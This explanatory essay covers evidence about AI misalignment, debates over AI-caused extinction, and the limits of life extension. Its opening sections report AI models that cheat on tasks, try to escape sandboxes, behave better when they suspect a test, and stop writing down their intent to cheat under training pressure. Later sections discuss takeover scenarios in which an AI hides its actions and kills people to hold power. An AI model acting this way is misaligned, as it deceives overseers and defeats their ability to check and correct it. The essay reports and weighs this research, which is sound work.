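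Part of the trouble with Mythos 5 came from Anthropic's decision to leave out some training tasks that were impossible by design and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic suspected that these tasks made the model lazy, and its employees found a version trained without them more usable, so it released that version. In a later experiment, Anthropic gave a half-trained Mythos 5 a broader set of such tasks. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, against 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now thinks that leaving the tasks out was a mistake. This is a mild case of what Carlsmith's third premise describes, since the less safe system was the more attractive one to release.

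AI may be able to find fixes for misalignment faster than people can. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten failures in small open models, including deception, reward hacking and power-seeking. The agents proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour on a single chip, and kept improving them. Their best methods reduced all ten failures on tests the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

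Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison was uneven, however, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the AI's score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. The trained model scored 65% on alignment, close to the 72% for the version Anthropic released. A weaker AI can apparently help align a stronger one, at least when the capability gap is small and the failures are known.

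Chen and colleagues caution that this has limits. Their agents need a test to improve against, and no such test exists for failures that nobody has noticed. Some failures may appear only in work that lasts days, which would slow each experiment and might make alignment improve more slowly than capability. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of their 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

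### When a model knows it is being tested

A safety test is informative only if a model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. A model might always behave well when it suspects a test and misbehave half the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 90% of test runs, testers will see misbehaviour in only 5% of them. In its September assessment, Anthropic warns that testing will probably become harder as models improve, partly because they may recognise a test and behave better during it.

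Falling rates of misbehaviour are open to the same doubt. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. The improvement could come from better training, or from the models' awareness that they were being evaluated. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

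A model that suspects it is being tested can also look worse. In the simulated hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were fake. This isn't reassuring, because models can't reliably tell a simulation from reality. Mythos 5 had written much the same thing while on the real internet.

Reading a model's reasoning helps only if the reasoning is candid. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might be doing real harm, the model acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time. That rose to 27% when the question came as a private note that no operator would read. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised models whose reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Under strong training pressure, the models kept cheating but stopped writing about it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic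 Risk Report* that Anthropic disclosed exposing its models' reasoning to such grading pressure "quite a lot".

### How worried and sceptical readers interpret the evidence

In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, an article for the security company Sophos, Ross McKerchar writes that the break-ins are more about poor containment than about an AI attacker. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* adds that the break-ins would not have happened without prompting, and that it is unclear whether models are escaping on their own.

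Both are right that the models had instructions to break into something, and that a properly sealed test would have prevented the damage. But instructions to hack can't explain why Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs in Anthropic's sandbox tests, which used ordinary programming work.

Worried readers take small failures as a warning about larger ones. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports this interpretation of Gray Swan's results. Anthropic calls the incidents "valuable warning shots" and admits that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. It believes that current training can probably fix the specific faults, but considers the alignment of extremely powerful future models unsolved. A sceptic can accept all this and still point out that no experiment has yet shown a model's recklessness about a task turning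 into a settled aim that it puts above humanity's future.

METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report partly supports both sides. Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

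The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. Limited capability is a good reason to expect no catastrophe from the models METR considered, but it gives little reason to expect the same of their successors, because models can finish much longer tasks each year.

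## Could an AI kill everyone, and would it?

Public debate often uses the word "doom" for every bad outcome of advanced AI. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the word as a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe, from criminals with powerful new weapons to systems that escape human control. Those paths can lead to at least three different outcomes, and evidence for one is not always evidence for another.

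In a catastrophe with survivors, huge numbers of people die, but the rest can rebuild and still govern themselves. Scholars disagree about how many deaths make a global catastrophe. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, mentions thresholds of 10 million deaths and a tenth of the world's population. The other two endings are extinction and permanent disempowerment, which everyone might survive.

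"Loss of control" is a looser term than disempowerment, and it can include cases where people regain control a week later. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences.

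### Why people are hard to wipe out

ÓhÉigeartaigh reviewed the research on what could kill everyone. Such an event would have to reach virtually everywhere people live, leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children, and defeat every attempt to respond. Past disasters fell far short. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. Diseases that European colonists brought to the Americas killed an estimated 90% of the indigenous population, and even then many peoples survived. One group of scientists estimates that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill more than 5 billion people, mainly through famine, while another group expects less smoke and milder effects. ÓhÉigeartaigh concludes that extinction is "a very high bar", even for several of these threats together.

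The long survival of humans and their close ancestors implies that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending the species in any given year. But a hostile AI, unlike an asteroid, might search for survivors and change course when people adapt. ÓhÉigeartaigh also thinks that technologies nobody has developed yet plausibly pose the greatest direct risk of extinction, because the most destructive technologies so far are all recent.

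### RAND's attempt to rule extinction out

In May 2025 the research organisation RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Michael Vermeer with Lathrop and Moon. Vermeer explains their method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They tried to disprove it by looking for such a scenario in three cases, though failing to find one would not prove the hypothesis. They asked only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

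The team first considered nuclear war and found "no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction by this route. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, the team thinks some people would most likely survive. The explosions could not reach everyone, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all farmland.

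They were less sure about engineered disease, which they could not rule out as a cause of extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer says a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000, a disaster would have to kill more than 99.9999% of humanity. Communities that isolated themselves would be especially hard to reach. Vermeer still calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat.

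Humanity could still die out even with 800,000 survivors. If the deaths were spread evenly, a town of 20,000 would have two survivors, who would have to feed themselves and find other people. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes RAND's warning that a viable population could still face a high risk of extinction, because it would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe.

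The third case was malicious geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to cause harm. The team judged that speeding up ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The team calls this a "true extinction threat" and a potential refutation of its hypothesis. This is the clearest route to extinction among the cases, but the team admits that it is unclear what AI would contribute, and AI's role is harder to identify here than in the others.

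Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI would fail to cause extinction unless it had all of the following:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

The last requirement matters because an AI that killed the people who run power stations and repair data centres would soon shut down, perhaps with many people still alive. Vermeer still thinks it plausible that someone could build an AI that meets all four requirements, perhaps unintentionally.

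The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged current systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). To do so, they would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Several of these abilities match those on RAND's list, but none of them is enough to kill everyone.

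### Taking control first

In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such dangers, objects that RAND studied only three methods, all of them already known to people, and gave no reason why a future AI would limit itself to those. Its more important objection is that an AI could take control first and cause extinction later. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the population. An AI might likewise win control by showing overwhelming strength, or by spreading false beliefs and paying people to work for it. It could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time, if it wanted to.

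If the Observatory is right, most of the obstacles that RAND identified matter only while people can still resist. An AI in permanent control wouldn't need to hide a factory or catch isolated communities by surprise. But it would still have to manage without human workers, which RAND thought would require robots that could do many kinds of work.

But the Dutch example is evidence about how control is lost, not about what happens next. The occupiers murdered most of the country's Jews, while most other Dutch people survived the war. Control made mass killing possible, but the occupiers' aims determined whom they killed. An argument that AI could take over therefore supports a prediction of extinction only if combined with an argument about the AI's aims after taking over.

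An AI takeover might be gradual and not look like a conquest. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, a researcher who has worked on "gradual disempowerment" writes that humanity could lose power and die out either quickly, through a rogue AI, or slowly.

Truthdig's essay *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* (2023) criticises appeals to unknown technology, such as the argument that a superintelligence's inventions would look like magic to us, as a smartphone would to a Neanderthal. The essay objects that once magic is allowed, any outcome is possible, and no evidence could favour the prediction that AI destroys us over the prediction that it doesn't.

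Defenders can answer that a beginner may confidently expect to lose to a chess grandmaster without foreseeing any of the moves. But that confidence rests on the records of thousands of games, and there are no records of contests between humanity and a superintelligence. One can reasonably suspect that RAND's three cases don't cover every danger, but near-certainty that an AI could kill everyone is much harder to justify.

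### Why an indifferent AI might kill people

RAND researchers thought extinction implausible unless someone intended it. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares of MIRI describes how it could happen as a side effect of a superintelligence seeking resources for some unrelated purpose, with no concern for people.

Plants, animals and people contain energy that such an AI could use. Soares argues that the AI could take this energy as well as the much larger supply from the Sun and the asteroids. An indifferent AI would gain by doing so if the energy it obtained exceeded the energy needed to collect it. If the AI surrounded the Sun with machines to capture its light, the Earth would freeze even without an attack.

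He adds that a superintelligence might also want to kill people because, having built one superintelligence, they might build another that could threaten it. Killing everyone would be less trouble than watching them forever while clever people tried to evade the surveillance.

RAND and Soares don't directly contradict each other, because RAND studied weapons and Soares is thinking of industry on a scale that no human civilisation has approached. An AI that already controlled the planet wouldn't need to meet RAND's first requirement, having the objective of causing extinction, because growing its industry without regard for humans would be enough to kill everyone.

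This is the most direct argument for extinction considered here, but it depends heavily on the assumption that the AI is utterly indifferent to us. When readers challenged it, Soares repeated that he was describing only such an AI, and that he had not tried to prove that an AI would be unlikely to care about us at all. He does believe this, because he thinks making an AI care even slightly is almost as hard as solving alignment altogether.

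### Trade and coexistence

Powerful creatures often leave weaker ones alone. People protect bees because bees pollinate crops, swim away from jellyfish instead of exterminating them, and hardly ever think about plankton. On this view, greater ability need not make killing more attractive, because it also makes avoidance and cooperation easier. Katja Grace has argued that people don't trade with ants mainly because the two can't communicate. Ants could do useful work in small spaces if we could explain the job and agree on terms. People and AI systems don't face that barrier, because they can already talk to each other.

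Soares answers with the example of horses, whose numbers fell sharply when cars replaced them. Many of the remaining horses are alive because some people like them. A sufficiently advanced AI could turn the materials in a human body into something that served it better than a human trading partner would. The species living beside us today are also a biased sample, since they are the ones we haven't destroyed. Human indifference did not protect the rainforest species that died out when people cleared the land for other reasons.

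Trade therefore protects people best while an AI still needs them. Robots that met RAND's requirement, by letting an AI run without human maintainers, would also remove much of its reason to keep us. Coexistence is a good argument against a sudden massacre by an AI that depends on human workers, but a weaker one about the century after that dependence ends. People keep bees and horses without letting them govern themselves, so coexistence also gives little protection against disempowerment.

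### How little would sparing humanity cost?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to Soares by asking how much more an AI would gain by letting everyone die. He guessed between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could eventually obtain. Keeping the Earth habitable might slow its expansion by about a month, which hardly matters to a system that can still expand into the rest of the universe.

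If keeping people alive would take so little of an AI's resources, even a very slight wish for them to survive could be reason enough to do it. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment and other aims that bring them little material benefit. In an exchange reprinted in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* (2024), Christiano adds that humans, the only highly intelligent species we know, devote more than a millionth of their resources to the wishes of weaker creatures. Developers also train AI systems to imitate people and to be kind to them, so he finds it odd to be confident that such systems would end up with less than a millionth of our kindness.

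Soares doubts that people have the kind of concern Christiano describes. He thinks that if we met a young alien civilisation, we would want to improve it by our own standards rather than simply grant its wishes. An AI might likewise care about something resembling humanity and replace us with it. Or it might grant wishes so literally that only the most careful people survived. He argues that there are many ways of caring about weaker beings, and that most of them would not keep us alive. He was not sure he would put his confidence above 90%.

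Another difficulty is that an AI that cares slightly about humanity might not give up even a small share of its resources for us. A billionth of everything it could reach might be an entire galaxy. If each additional galaxy were worth as much to it as the first, it would give one up only if it cared about humanity more than about everything it could do with a galaxy. If extra resources mattered less to it the more it had, as extra money does to most people, losing a galaxy would barely matter to it. Christiano's argument works only if AI systems value extra resources in this second way or care about us more than slightly.

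He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. He thought the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover was conflict among powerful AI systems, in which a delay of a few days could make one of them lose the war. A weaker system might also kill large numbers of people because it had no safer way to defeat them. It would not help people in either situation that sparing them takes few resources.

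### From takeover to extinction

Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025) assumes that misaligned AI systems have already seized effectively all power, and estimates how many people would then die. In that scenario, he expects about half of humanity to die on average, and puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. The table shows how he arrives at the 25%.

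| Cause of extinction after a takeover | Greenblatt's estimate | Would slight concern for people prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion makes the Earth unliveable | 15% | Usually |
| AI kills people to win or keep power | 5% | Probably not |
| AI actively wants people dead, or drastically changed | 4% | Probably not |

The average of one half combines the quarter of takeovers in which everyone dies with the rest, in which about 35% of people die. Even 35% would be a catastrophe of unprecedented scale.

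The largest entry depends on whether the AI wants to keep people alive at all. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that it would, at least slightly. It might care about people a little for their own sake, or it might expect a reward from someone who does, such as aliens it could meet later. He allows that a slight preference might not be enough. An impatient AI might refuse to wait a month to spare people, rival AI systems might be in an industrial race, or the AI might never get round to something so low on its list, as often happens with people and organisations.

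A reader who shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions could not put the chance of even slight concern above 10 to 15%, and most of that came from the possible aliens. If that figure replaced Greenblatt's 85% and his other assumptions stayed the same, industrial expansion would kill most or all of humanity in nearly 90% of takeovers, instead of about 25%. They disagree almost entirely about this one number, which no experiment on present systems can measure. In a comment on Soares's essay, Greenblatt first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and later lowered it to about 20%.

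All of these percentages are conditional on a takeover. Someone who thought a takeover had a 10% chance of happening and accepted Greenblatt's 25% would put the chance of extinction by that route at 2.5% and the chance of disempowerment with survivors at 7.5%. For that person, the arguments about power-seeking would mostly be reasons to expect disempowerment with survivors rather than extinction.

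Greenblatt doesn't think such differences should much change what people do about AI, since a takeover would be terrible either way. Christiano agrees that a takeover would be terrible but considers the exaggeration harmful, because people who insist everyone would certainly die look unreasonable. He thinks a 50% chance of billions of deaths would make their case almost as well. Another participant pointed out that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies.

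The numbers also depend on what counts as survival. An AI with only a slight concern for people might boil the oceans and keep humanity in a shelter, or scan everyone's brain and run the copies on computers. Greenblatt does not count the copying as death if the person accepts it, or would accept it after reflection. Someone who believes that a copy is a different person would count it as extinction. In the earlier comment, he also did not count it as killing if an AI let everyone live out a normal human lifespan and then allowed civilisation to end. In that future, the human species would die out, but the lifespans of people alive today would be neither shortened nor extended.

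## How much longer would people live if diseases were cured or ageing slowed?

An AI that prevented every death from cancer would probably add only a few years to the average life, because the risk of dying from other causes would still rise with age. An AI that stopped the overall risk of death from rising with age could add centuries.

### How the risk of death rises with age

In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz showed the Royal Society that death rates rise exponentially over much of adult life, as Kirkwood (2015) recounts in *Deciphering death*. The Gompertz law has a short formula:

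hazard at age x = a × e^(bx)

The number a sets the overall level of the hazard, and b sets how steeply it rises with age. In *A unifying theory of aging and mortality*, the best fit for American men in 2010–2019 is a = 0.000058 and b = 0.085, and the formula works well from about age 40. The hazard doubles every 0.693/b years (0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2), or about eight years here. It rises about 9% with each year of age, close to the 10% that de Grey used. A man of 80 is about 30 times as likely to die within the year as a man of 40.

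The law is only an approximation. Kirkwood notes that other patterns exist in some species and among the very old. Many records show human death rates rising more slowly after about age 80, although errors in the data may explain much of this, according to *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors*.

If a medical advance halved the risk of dying at every age, a man of 70 would face the risk that a man of 62 faces today. For the rest of his life, he would face today's risk for a man eight years younger, so he would live about eight years longer.

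If medicine cuts the death rate at every age by a share s, people gain about ln(1/(1 − s))/b years, where b is the exponential rate at which the death rate rises with age. A 25% cut adds 3.4 years, a 90% cut adds 27 and a 99% cut adds 54. The formula for American men gives an average lifespan of about 79 years. If the death rate kept doubling every eight years of age, medicine would have to cut it by about 99.8% at every age to raise the average to the 150 years that Amodei predicts.

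### Why curing one disease adds so little

If a new drug saves a 75-year-old from cancer, heart disease, stroke and infections remain as dangerous to them as before, and the danger keeps doubling with age. In Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*, Olshansky, the public-health researcher who thinks older kinds of medical progress are nearly exhausted, compares the problem to "a game of Whac-a-Mole" because the longer people live, the more diseases appear and the faster they come.

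Demographers use a cause-deleted life table to estimate the effect of curing a disease. They set the death rate from that disease to zero, leave the other death rates unchanged, and recalculate how long people would live. *The adult mortality profile by cause of death*, a study of ten Latin American countries, describes the result as a counterfactual exercise, not a forecast.

*Analysis of death causes of residents in poverty-stricken Areas in 2020* estimates that life expectancy in Liangshan, a prefecture in China, would have been 2.77 years higher without heart disease and 1.78 years higher without cancer. Life expectancy there was 76.25 years. The figures will differ in richer places, which have a different mix of diseases, but the Gompertz formula suggests gains of a similar size. Under that formula, curing a disease that caused a quarter of all deaths at every age would lengthen the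 average life by only about 3.4 years.

Prevention has the same limit. According to *The Impact of 51 Risk Factors on Life Expectancy in Canada*, eliminating all 51 risks, including smoking and high blood pressure, would add 6.26 years to men's life expectancy and 5.05 years to women's.

In 2025 the pension consultancy WTW made what it calls crude and subjective estimates of how AI might change life expectancy in the United Kingdom over the next decade. It put the gain from a cure for Alzheimer's disease at about three months. The disease mostly kills people old enough to face a high risk of dying from something else. Doubling the effectiveness of cancer treatment would add six months, and a general improvement in diet and exercise would add a year. All seven of WTW's scenarios together would add a couple of years.

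It also considered an extreme case, in which Amodei's century of medical progress arrives within ten years. A standard model projects that a 65-year-old's remaining life expectancy will rise from about 23 years to about 30 over the next hundred years. If that rise happened within a decade, a 65-year-old would live to about 95 on average. Amodei expects the same amount of progress to produce lifespans of 150. The model extrapolates from past improvements in death rates, while Amodei also counts on treatments for ageing that have no precedent in that data.

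Estimates for single diseases understate what an AI could achieve by curing many, because each cure adds more years than the one before. Suppose ten diseases each cause a tenth of all deaths at every age. Curing the first adds only 1.2 years, but curing the ninth halves the remaining death rate and adds eight. An AI that cured nine of the ten would add 27 years in total, which is a large gain but far less than a doubling of lifespan.

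### If the risk of death stopped rising

If a person's hazard stayed at 0.07% a year, roughly that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more years on average. Half of such people would still be alive after 990 years. With a constant hazard of h a year, the average remaining life is 1/h, which here is 1/0.0007, and the share of people still alive after t years is e^(−ht).

The 0.07% figure is slightly high for people in good health. *The Potential Impact of AI on Human Longevity* (Society of Actuaries, 2025) includes a table of death rates among American employees with workplace pensions. At age 20, the rates are 0.06% for men and 0.02% for women, which would mean average lifespans of about 1,700 and 5,000 years. But when death rates are this low, small added dangers shorten the average greatly. If wars or disasters killed an additional one person in a thousand each year,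 the average of 1,400 years would fall to about 590. The calculation also assumes that the world stays as safe as it is now for longer than most states have existed.

Most people alive when such a treatment arrived would be older than 20. The table uses the formula for American men to estimate the average number of years a man would have left if treatment began at different ages.

| Age when the change begins | No change | Hazard halved | Hazard doubles every 16 years instead of 8 | Hazard stops rising |
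|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 48 | 65 | 575 |
| 50 | 31 | 38 | 48 | 246 |
| 65 | 19 | 25 | 27 | 69 |

Ageing at half speed would give a man of 40 an extra 25 years, about three times as much as halving his risk of dying at every age. For a man of 65, it would add little more than halving the risk would, because his risk is already high and slower ageing would not lower it. Even if his risk stopped rising altogether, he would gain only about 50 years. To gain centuries, he would need a treatment that lowered his risk to a young man's and kept it there. Biologists would have to determine whether any treatment can slow or reverse ageing in people.

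### What has happened since 1990

In 2024 Olshansky and three colleagues published "Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century" in the journal *Nature Aging*. By "radical life extension" they mean a rise in life expectancy of about three years per decade, roughly what rich countries achieved in the 20th century. The increase they doubt is therefore far smaller than one that would raise the average lifespan to 150.

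The researchers used death rates from 1990 to 2019 for the eight countries where people live longest (Australia, France, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland), and for the United States and Hong Kong. They calculated life expectancy for each year and checked whether it had kept rising at the 20th-century pace. Gains had slowed almost everywhere. South Korea and Hong Kong were exceptions because, according to the researchers, their large gains came only recently. University of Illinois Chicago's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing* reports that life expectancy in the longest-lived populations has risen by an average of 6.5 years since 1990. At the older pace, it would have risen by 8.7 years.

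*Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* also calculates that, at current death rates, an average of 5.1% of girls and 1.8% of boys born today would reach 100. In Hong Kong, which had the highest percentages, 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys would.

Each extra year has also become harder to gain. Raising men's life expectancy from 82 to 83 would take a 9.5% cut in death rates from all causes, close to the 8% that the Gompertz formula gives for American men. Raising women's from 88 to 89 would take a 20.3% cut, much more than the formula suggests. The team found that deaths now fall within a narrower range of ages, which may be part of the reason. This narrowing means that the risk of death rises more steeply with age, so the same percentage cut adds less time. The team concluded that a life expectancy of 110 would require curing or eliminating most of today's major causes of death.

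Fight Aging!'s blog post *Progress Isn't Fast Enough* quotes the study's finding that death rates at ages 65 and over in the longest-lived populations fell by 30.2% between 1990 and 2019. That is about 1.2% a year, while de Grey's escape velocity needs about 10% a year to cancel the rise in the risk of death with age. Repeating that improvement over the next three decades would add only 2.5 years to life expectancy at birth.

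All these results cover a period when nobody was slowing human ageing. According to the study, radical life extension remains implausible this century "until it becomes possible to modulate the biological rate of aging". Olshansky calls the limit "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall", and he wants more funding for research into ageing.

The study relies on period life expectancy, which can dip temporarily without shortening the lives of any generation by much. In *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025) instead studied cohorts, or people born in the same year. They used six methods to forecast the remaining deaths in each cohort born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries.

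Among people born between 1900 and 1938, life expectancy in the country where it was highest rose by 0.46 years with each birth year. If that had continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. The six methods instead forecast gains of 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year, which is 37% to 52% slower, and in their forecasts none of the cohorts lives to 100 on average.

Andrade and colleagues checked whether the forecasting methods were too pessimistic by testing five of them on people born between 1919 and 1938, whose lifespans are already known. Some underestimated how long these people would live, but not by enough to explain the whole slowdown. More than half of the slowdown comes from smaller reductions in deaths before the age of five. So few young children now die in rich countries that there is little left to gain, and this part of the slowdown has already happened for everyone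 in the study. Even when the team doubled the forecast rate of improvement at all ages, gains remained slower than before.

That makes the slowdown hard to dismiss as a forecasting error, but doubling the usual rate of improvement is still a mild test because it comes nowhere near stopping the rise in hazard. A person born in 2000 will be 60 in 2060, so a treatment developed by then could still change their remaining decades. The researchers say that medical breakthroughs could make their forecasts wrong and that their results are not evidence for or against a biological limit.

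Regional records give another reason not to treat the slowdown as a sign of such a limit. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) compared 450 regions of Western Europe. Between the 1990s and the 2010s, the average annual gain in life expectancy fell from 101 days to 65 for men and from 72 to 40 for women. In the tenth of regions where people lived longest, it fell less, from 90 days to 77 for men and from 60 to 44 for women. Progress slowed most in the regions furthest behind, but if people everywhere were close to a fixed limit, it should have slowed most in the regions closest to that limit. The slowdown was also strongly associated with deaths between the ages of 55 and 74, many of which better health care and healthier habits might prevent.

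These figures are hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's claim that medicine already gives people back about four months for every year they age. The Western European average in the 2010s was about two months for men and less than six weeks for women, and it was falling. Present progress therefore doesn't support his prediction that people will get back more than twelve months per year by 2030, which would require AI to reverse the trend within a few years.

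### Can past trends rule out a new kind of treatment?

Most of Olshansky's critics accept his data but dispute his paper's title. In *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, de Grey agrees that lifespans will rise by more than another decade only if medicine makes fundamental breakthroughs against ageing. But he objects that Olshansky's title calls such breakthroughs implausible, and that "no basis for such an assertion is given".

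De Grey has a point about the title, which leaves out a condition stated in the paper. The study doesn't estimate how likely a treatment for ageing is, and it says that past data can't justify any numerical estimate of what such treatments would do. Blagosklonny (2021), in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, makes a related point about the longest individual lives. Treatments that slow ageing have lengthened maximum lifespan in animals, but nobody has yet applied them to people, so the human record can't show their effect.

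Fight Aging! adds that most of the century is still to come, and that medicine has changed enormously since the 1950s. That is a fair reason not to predict failure confidently, but old-age death rates fell by only about 1.2% a year during three of those decades. More time will bring radical life extension only if researchers develop a different approach. The blog argues that they have begun to, since companies are now trying to treat ageing itself, but it acknowledges that nobody knows how well the first therapies will work.

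In 2000, the biologist Steven Austad bet Olshansky that the first person to live to 150 had already been born. Austad calls the new study compelling about the recent past but says it "changes nothing about our bet", because they always agreed that living to 150 would require a breakthrough in treating ageing, probably by the middle of this century. They disagree about whether that breakthrough will come. The demographic evidence has shifted the debate from trends in life expectancy to the biology of ageing.

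### What actuaries think AI might add

Pension funds pay people for as long as they live, so a fund that underestimates lifespans can run short of money. WTW calculates that seven extra years of life, its extreme case, would make a typical British scheme's promised pensions cost about 25% more. Actuaries therefore have a practical reason to decide whether past trends are still a good guide to future lifespans.

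Emily Dave, an actuary who specialises in longevity, argues in the Society of Actuaries collection that past trends may not be a reliable guide to future death rates. The usual models are built on the assumption that whatever lowered death rates in the past will continue to do so at a similar pace, and AI has no close parallel in the data. She would rather forecast each cause of change separately, including progress in AI, and then combine the results. This method can allow for an unprecedented breakthrough, but someone has to guess its size. Dave accepts that it relies more on subjective judgement and would still need to be based partly on historical data. Another contributor, Stefanos Orfanos, notes that past improvements usually came gradually enough for actuaries to adjust their methods.

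Contributors to the collection who estimate the size of AI's effect expect it to be small. Gordon Woo expects AI to halve drug development time and suggests that life expectancy in the United States might rise by five years between 2030 and 2055, compared with 3.3 years between 1990 and 2015. That would be a large improvement on recent experience but slower than the 20th-century pace that Olshansky considers implausible.

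Nate Worrell and Lisanne Horvat-Gitsels ran 100,000 simulations of future death rates and then added the effects they thought AI might have. The median remaining life expectancy of a 50-year-old rose by 2.2 years, from 33.7 to 35.9 for men and from 35.2 to 37.4 for women. In a separate scenario, faster progress against ageing itself added only 0.3 years. That result follows largely from their assumption that AI would bring about 50 years of expected progress in 37 years. They did not model a treatment that stopped the risk of death from rising with age, so their estimate is little guide to how much that would extend life.

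Earlier scenarios in *Breaking the Dam* (Faragher, 2023), a magazine article co-written with actuaries, assume that some of the best-known results from experiments on mice would roughly carry over to people. If drugs that remove worn-out cells became available immediately, 65-year-old women would gain two years of life expectancy by 2040. Treatments that cut death rates by 55% over ten years, a figure based on unusually long-lived mice, would give them six years. A second cut of the same size from 2050 would bring the gain to ten years. Together, the two cuts would lower death rates by about 80%, but the remaining rate would still double with every eight years of age.

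## Can ageing be treated, and how much could AI speed up the work?

The risk of death keeps rising with age because the body gets worse at maintaining itself. Much of this decline happens inside cells. Errors build up in DNA, damaged proteins accumulate, and telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes, shorten as cells divide. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, become less efficient. Some cells, called senescent cells, stop dividing without dying and release substances that inflame surrounding tissue. The stem cells that should replace worn-out tissue become less active. The chemical marks that control which genes each cell uses also change over the years.

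Biologists call changes like these the hallmarks of ageing, and they overlap with the seven kinds of damage that de Grey hoped to repair. Nobody knows how much each one contributes to ageing or which ones cause the others. This makes drugs hard to design, because a drug that removed only a consequence of ageing would not stop the cause.

### Evidence that the speed of ageing can change

A laboratory mouse lives for two or three years. The naked mole-rat, a rodent of about the same size, can live for more than 30, and a bowhead whale for more than 200. All three are mammals with similar kinds of cells, so the chemistry of mammalian tissue doesn't fix how fast it wears out. But these differences evolved through changes to many genes over millions of years. A doctor would have to slow ageing in an adult whose genes are already set and whose cells already have some damage.

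Drugs that lengthen the lives of adult mice are closer to what a doctor would need. According to *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs*, a 2026 review, many studies of such drugs had serious weaknesses. Some used a single inbred strain or compared the treated mice with untreated ones that died unusually young. Other laboratories repeated few of these studies. The Interventions Testing Program, which the US National Institute on Aging supports, tries to avoid these problems. It tests drugs in genetically varied mice of both sexes and runs every experiment at three sites, with enough animals for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% change in lifespan. It also publishes its failures as well as its successes.

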